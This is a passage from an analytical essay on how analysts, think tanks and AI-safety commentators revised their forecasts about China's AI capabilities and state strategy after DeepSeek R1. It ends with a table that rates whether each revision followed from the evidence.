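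The company wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. This claim fit events less well at first, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest open model so far, two months later. Alibaba's closed preview of Qwen4-Max and Beijing's draft export rules came in the autumn and fit the claim better.

Jeffrey Ding, a co-author of the sceptical 2023 article on Chinese AI, criticised the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI). He complained that Amodei's date for transformative AI had slipped from 2026–2027 to 2028 without explanation, and compared Anthropic to a church that keeps announcing the end of the world. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic expected such AI to have arrived by 2028, which could mean late 2027.

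Ding's deeper objection is that countries take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology such as electricity, whereas Anthropic expects armies to use new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replied that China is slow to spread new technology, and that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes a decade to affect national power, China has more time to make its own chips in response to the controls, and a one-year lead in models is worth less. One reader commented that Ding was too dismissive of the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which is why Anthropic thinks AI will be different from earlier technologies.

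### Aschenbrenner and the think tanks

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published any revision of his claims about China. Two detailed retrospectives on *Situational Awareness* came out in 2026, but an AI model did most of the research and writing for both, so they are weak evidence of how experts judge the essay. It is defensible for him to keep his main conclusion, since he had argued that China could get close. He has more reason to revise his views that Chinese companies would need stolen algorithms to get close and that open models would struggle to keep up.

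The research firm Rhodium Group responded quickly. In February 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed five assumptions behind American AI policy and set out what supported and what threatened each:

- Chip controls will hold back China's own chipmaking.
- Washington can confine Chinese AI competition to China's home market.
- Other countries will come to depend on American AI technology.
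- American companies can protect their investments in frontier models from free-riders.
- AI will need a huge increase in energy supply.

Rhodium kept the view that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, reasoning that developers would use DeepSeek's savings to build bigger models. It changed its assessment of who would supply the world's models, writing that the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's models "already compromises" the assumption that American models would be the default platform. This was a good revision because it concerned the part of American policy that R1 most directly affected, and download counts later supported it.

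Rhodium also thought Washington would probably extend its ban to weaker chips. Washington did so with the H20 in April 2025, but the Trump administration later reversed the decision. Rhodium thought Beijing was unlikely to restrict open source soon, and Beijing did not propose its export rules until 20 months later. Rhodium also reported that American officials expected China to fall further behind as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100 generation, filled American data centres. By 2026 the tests showed no clear increase in China's lag.

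Rhodium Group has since tried to replace assumptions with measurements. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) compares China with the United States and its allies at each layer of the AI industry, by market size, share of supply and technical ability. The paper includes gas turbines, older types of chips and telecoms equipment because China has strengths in these areas that a comparison of language models would not show.

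Asia Society questioned the idea of an AI race. It noted that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and argued that AI has no finish line after which one country is permanently ahead. Anthropic also rejected the idea of a finish line in its 2026 paper, but still considered a lead of one or two years decisive enough to base policy on.

Other writers have replaced the national AGI project with licensing. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai releases an imaginary GLM 6, and the Party decides the model is not dangerous enough to suppress but starts examining the hacking abilities of later models before their release. In another, officials copy Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software, and Chinese companies share their strongest models in a similar way. Beijing's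 draft rules resemble the licensing scenario, although they control exports and not every release within China. In both scenarios, the state acts as a gatekeeper for private companies, which fits the evidence up to late 2026 better than nationalisation does.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Some of the sharpest criticism of earlier views came from within the AI safety community. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong user collected confident statements that China was neither able nor willing to compete. The user complained that people who prided themselves on Bayesian updating had not admitted their mistakes, and asked whether their case for slowing AI development had depended on Western labs being the only serious ones.

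Critics mainly cited a podcast remark by Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that when he said it, about two years earlier, only American companies were driving the race, and that others had joined since. He compared the criticism to blaming the 2008 recession on someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession.

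The comparison doesn't quite work, because a recession is a present condition, while a risk concerns what may happen later. If Chinese developers could become serious competitors within two years, there was already some risk when Leahy spoke. He did say that he had changed his mind and that the world was in a worse state, but he also argued that his earlier statement had not been a mistake.

The journalist Garrison Lovely had a better defence. He had written about the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the recommendations. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim, but he did not rule out that China was racing.

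On LessWrong he conceded that DeepSeek had probably made the Party more interested in AGI, and that part of a comment he had quoted from the researcher Gwern had not held up well. He still thought neither government was racing. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested "consolidating large amounts of compute" into nationalised or government-contracted projects, and quoted *AI 2027*'s passage about the CDZ.

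This is a good answer because it names something observers could see, and R1 did not meet that description. By this test, China was not racing towards AGI in late 2026, as far as the public record shows. The original poster objected that a race needs no central project and that China had "obviously" caught up. But this objection changes the question from what the government is doing to how good the models are, and government tests still found Chinese models months behind.

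One commenter said people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and wrong to expect a secretive Manhattan Project. But it did not follow that China would never slow down and that slowing Western AI was therefore pointless, which remained the original poster's own theory. Another commenter defended the older view that China lacks compute and that its leaders value stability and control. R1 and the later models give little reason to abandon that view, since a government can value control and still let a company release a chatbot.

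### Which revisions followed from the evidence

| Assumption | Who | Before | After | Kind of response | Did it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lag | Kokotajlo and colleagues | A year or more, the usual estimate in 2024 | Six months | Number | Yes, and later tests agreed |
| Lasting lag | AI Futures Project | Compute decides the race | The same, with R1 credited to an early stock of chips | Added explanation | Partly; later Chinese models weaken it |
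| Lasting lag | Anthropic | Without enough chips, China has no comparable AI for a time | A lead of 12–24 months if Washington closes the loopholes | Number and added explanation | The loopholes are real, but the size of the lead is a guess |
| Secrecy | Rhodium Group | American models will be the world's default | Open Chinese models may replace them | Mechanism | Yes |
| State direction | romeo | Beijing merges the AI laboratories from 2026 | Beijing subsidises chipmakers first | Mechanism | Yes, though his dates for Chinese chips are speculative |
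| State direction | Lovely | No evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI | The same, with a test | Nothing | Yes |
| China's importance | Leahy | No appreciable risk outside the West | Others have joined the race | Added explanation | The new view does, but the defence of the old one doesn't |
| China's importance | FutureSearch | China plays a major part | Probably a smaller one | Number | No |
| Open models fall behind | Aschenbrenner | The leading laboratories stop publishing and open models struggle | No known revision | Nothing | No |

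The "before" estimate in the first row comes from the literature because *AI 2027* had no earlier published figure of its own for China's lag.

The scenario authors who changed their view of China most did so largely because they changed their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. Dean moved the date about six years later and ended up with a scenario in which China could win. *AI 2027*'s lead authors also moved their estimates later during 2025, then brought them forward by about a year and a half in early 2026, FutureSearch reported. By their own argument, each change should alter China's chances, because a later date gives it more time to make chips. R1 and its successors provide little evidence about the date, so forecasters can agree on everything the models revealed about Chinese companies and still disagree about which country is likely to lead.
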